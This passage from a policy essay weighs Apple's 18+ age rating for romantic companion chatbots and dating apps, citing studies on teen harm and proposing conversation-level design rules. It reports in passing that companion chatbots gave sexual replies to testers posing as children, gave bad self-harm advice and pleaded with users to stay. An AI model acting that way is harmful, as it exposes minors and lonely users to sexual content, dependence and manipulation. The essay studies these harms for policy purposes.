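Critics who find the line too narrow can cite almost every kind of evidence on harm. More than half of the harmful interactions in the Character.AI test weren't sexual. The Raines' lawsuit concerns a general assistant. The MIT and OpenAI trial found signs of dependence among adults who discussed impersonal topics with a chatbot. A lonely 13-year-old can also come to rely on a chatbot that plays a friend, and bad advice about self-harm is no safer from that chatbot than from one that plays a boyfriend.

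None of the content descriptors on Apple's age-rating form covers emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm. The closest are the descriptors for health and wellness and the one for mature themes, which includes "psychological trauma or abuse" among its examples. A parent who reads the store page of a friendly companion app may not learn that it is a companion.

Rating every companion 18+ would fix that, but it would take conversation practice and emotional support away from teenagers who find them useful, to prevent harms whose frequency is unknown. Apple would also have to decide when ChatGPT becomes a companion, which is already difficult when the question is limited to romance. The laws on companion chatbots cover more than romantic ones, but mostly to impose duties such as crisis referrals, which an age rating can't impose.

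Apple could instead add a separate descriptor for lasting companions with a lower minimum age, as it did for social media. Parents would then know what the app is, and teenagers could still use some of them. Critics seem right that Apple's rule leaves out an important risk, but there is much weaker evidence that another 18+ rating is the answer.

### Older teenagers and ordinary romance

To people who think the 18+ line is too broad, it seems to forbid an ordinary part of growing up. A 17-year-old can read a love story, watch a romantic film and, in many countries, legally have a sexual relationship. Apple allows infrequent "mild romantic intimacy" in apps rated 13+. It also rates apps with unrestricted web access 16+, so a 16-year-old may use an app that opens almost any web page but not a romantic chatbot.

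The usual reply is that a chatbot, unlike a novel, responds to the user. It can know the user's name, remember last night's quarrel and send a message at midnight asking where the user has gone, and the story can continue for as long as the user keeps paying. This difference justifies treating a generated companion more strictly than a book.

The word "scripted" in Apple's definition is harder to justify. A dating simulation with prewritten lines is much closer to a novel than to Replika. It has a fixed number of scenes, a reviewer can read all of them, and it can't improvise sexual content or bad advice. None of the research on companions described here gives a reason to rate such a game 18+ if it has no sexual content. If Apple applies the descriptor to these games, the objection to the 18+ rating is right in their case.

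For generated companions, a compromise would be to rate mild romance 16+ and sexual content 18+, which matches how many people think about the difference between a 16-year-old and a 12-year-old. But developers would have to keep the character mild. Testers found that companions easily slip into sexual material, and App Review has little time to check whether one does. If a companion stayed romantic but not sexual through thousands of varied test conversations, its developer would have a fair case for a lower rating, but Apple's rule provides no way to make it.

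### Rules for conversations instead of apps

An age rating is set for a whole app before any conversation takes place, but any harm happens in particular conversations. Some critics therefore want rules about what a chatbot does, such as refusing sexual role-play with minors, breaking character when a user mentions suicide, and not pleading with users to stay. Such rules could protect a teenager who signed up with a false birth date, and some would also protect adults.

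The 2026 survey gives an example of what a rule like this might improve. Only 39% of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI said a chatbot had ever told them where to get mental health support. The figure was 48% among those who also felt lonely often or sometimes. Not all of these children needed help, but many who were never told where to get it may have. Changing an app's rating from 13+ to 18+ does not make its chatbot more likely to give this information to minors who keep using the app.

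Design rules only work if somebody can make a language model follow them. The testers who registered as children got sexual replies from a service that claimed to be suitable for 13-year-olds. Children can also avoid rules that apply only to minors by entering a false birthday. And parents can quickly set a download limit, but they can't check how a chatbot will behave after hundreds of conversations.

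It makes sense to use both an age rating and design rules. The rating can stop a child from downloading the chatbot, and if it fails, the design rules can still prevent harm in the conversation. The critics are right that Apple has chosen the cruder tool. But Apple doesn't operate these chatbots, and the companies that do could adopt design rules without waiting for Apple.

### Dating apps and the shared descriptor

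On a dating app, the danger comes from other people. Hart interviewed 46 Australians aged 18 to 21 who had used dating apps or similar adult platforms as children. Half had met a match in person while underage, and 17 had met adults, aged 18 to 40. One was 14 when he met a man in his early forties who knew his age. Eight had told a match their true age before meeting, and only two of them said this had stopped a meeting. A man paid one participant, then 14, for sex on three occasions.

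Hart recruited participants through advertisements, so the study can't show how common such meetings are. Participants were also recalling events from years earlier, and many had been sexting or drinking before they used the platforms. Still, a chatbot can't do this kind of harm by itself. Larger studies have found similar harms. The four-country survey found more online sexual harassment, and more sexual victimisation by adults and by peers, among adolescents who used dating apps. *Social epidemiology of online dating in U.S. early adolescents* cites other reports of insults, violence and pressure for sex or photos.

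The evidence on mental health is mixed. In the study by Nagata and colleagues, parents reported more symptoms of depression in adolescents who had used a dating app, by about 0.4 of a standard deviation. Only about 100 of the adolescents had used one, so the estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 0.08 to 0.76). Depressed teenagers may also be more likely to try dating apps. The Northwestern University researchers followed teenagers over time and found no significant difference in mental health between users and non-users after six months, but with about 35 users they could easily have missed a moderate one. The users were more likely to belong to a sexual or gender minority, and the researchers suggest the apps may offer these teenagers a community they can't find safely nearby.

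An adult rating is easier to defend for dating apps than for romantic chatbots because a safer dating app for teenagers is so hard to build. A chatbot company can change what its character says to minors, but a dating company doesn't control its users, so a child's safety depends on everyone, including the child, giving their true age. Tinder let teenagers aged 13 to 17 match with one another until 2016. *Sexual exploitation of children on dating platforms* describes a ban on under-18s that year after reports of adults posing as teenagers to have sexual contact with children.

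Like Google, other app raters treat dating as a separate category. The ESRB, an American ratings board best known for video games, classes dating apps as a special type of social media and rates them at least "Mature", for ages 17 and over.

Apple's joint descriptor is simpler for developers and covers apps that mix real people with AI characters. But a parent who sees "Dating and Relationships" on a store page can't tell whether the app would introduce a child to strangers or to a chatbot. These call for different conversations with the child, one about meeting people from the internet and the other about a character that is always available and always agrees. The joint descriptor also means Apple couldn't move mild AI romance to 16+ without first separating it from dating.

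Apple's rule for dating apps also has a gap. The second most used app in the Northwestern study was Yubo, which presents itself as a way to make friends, and a user of one such app called it "kid Tinder". Because Apple applies the descriptor based on intent, such apps can avoid it even if their teenage users treat them as dating apps. Apple could instead judge these apps by how people use the matching feature, which is a better guide to the danger.
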